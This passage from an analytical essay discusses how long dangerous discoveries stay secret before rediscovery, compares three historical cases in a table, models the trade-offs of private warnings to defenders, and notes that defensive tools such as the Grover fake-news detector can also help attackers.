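The time defenders have includes the time an attacker needs to build the weapon after rediscovering the idea. Joseph Rotblat had Turner's idea about plutonium within a month or two, but using it required years of work and enormous factories. If rediscovery takes one year on average and building the weapon takes another four, the defenders have about five years.

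Ideally, defenders would prepare before anyone makes the dangerous discovery. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which somebody could have invented before the car. He thinks preparing this early is generally difficult, because people must foresee which technology will come next and what it will do. Someone who has already made a discovery and withheld it has much less to guess, and can start on the defence while others are still looking.

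### Estimating how long a secret will last

Rediscovery tends to be quick when people can see in advance that a result would be important, many of them are searching, and they can test possible answers cheaply. Published components and hints speed it up further. A secret tends to last when the result's importance becomes clear only after the discovery, few people are looking, tests are expensive or unreliable, or the discovery depends on scarce equipment or other unpublished work.

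| | Linux kernel flaw, 2026 | Google's quantum circuits, 2026 | IBM's differential cryptanalysis, 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance visible beforehand | Yes | Yes | Partly, since people wanted to break ciphers but did not know this method |
| Searchers | Many, often with AI | A small field, with more after the announcement | Few outside governments |
| Checking an answer | Cheap | Cheap | Difficult on DES, easier on weaker ciphers |
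| Published components | The program's source code | The key technique | The cipher, but not the reasons for its design |
| Hints | Apparently none | Exact performance figures | Few |
| Time to rediscovery | Nine hours | About a year, or two months from the announcement | About 14 years |
| Time needed for a defence | Days or weeks | Years | None for DES, which IBM had already strengthened |

The kernel flaw failed the test almost at once, although the second finder also reported it to the developers. Google's secret also failed, but this did little immediate harm because nobody had a quantum computer that could run the circuits. IBM's secret passed for DES users because the defence was already built into the cipher.

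### What defenders lose

IBM's silence also kept its knowledge from people who designed other ciphers. The designers of FEAL, a Japanese cipher that academics broke, could have made it stronger if they had known what IBM knew. Anyone who keeps a discovery secret will overestimate the benefit if they count only the attackers who don't learn of it.

A simple example shows how much it matters whether defenders know the secret. Suppose that a defence takes three months to prepare and that the chance that no attacker has rediscovered the secret halves every six months. If the holder publishes immediately, users are exposed for three months. If the holder tells nobody, an attacker finds the secret after about nine months on average. Even if the defenders notice the attacker's discovery the same day, users are still exposed for three months while they prepare, so silence has delayed the exposure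 without reducing it. But if the holder tells the defenders privately at the start, they have a 71 per cent chance of finishing before an attacker finds the secret, and the average exposure falls to about two weeks.

Complete silence is even worse when an attacker makes the discovery and keeps it quiet, because defenders may not start work on a defense for years. Private warnings are risky too, since any recipient could leak them.

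The value of a warning also depends on what defenders could find for themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that Facebook employed many AI researchers and might well discover a threat to its platform before an attacker did. A small company or a hospital is much less likely to. If a technology has only one obvious misuse, defenders probably know about it already. A warning is worth more when there are many hidden weaknesses and the holder has found one that nobody was watching.

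Restrictions on research can keep defenders from gaining knowledge that nobody has yet. AI Impacts describes a circular problem in geoengineering, where opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown the technique to be safe, but researchers cannot show this without experiments. It also says that building fewer nuclear power stations slowed progress in making them cheap and safe. Someone who keeps a result secret can still share it with defenders later, which is impossible if the research was never done.

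Defensive knowledge can also help attackers. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, an AI model that wrote fake news, partly to help people learn to detect such articles. When the team used a detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. An attacker with the same detector could discard the articles it caught and publish the rest. This is a reason to give such tools to defenders without making them freely available.
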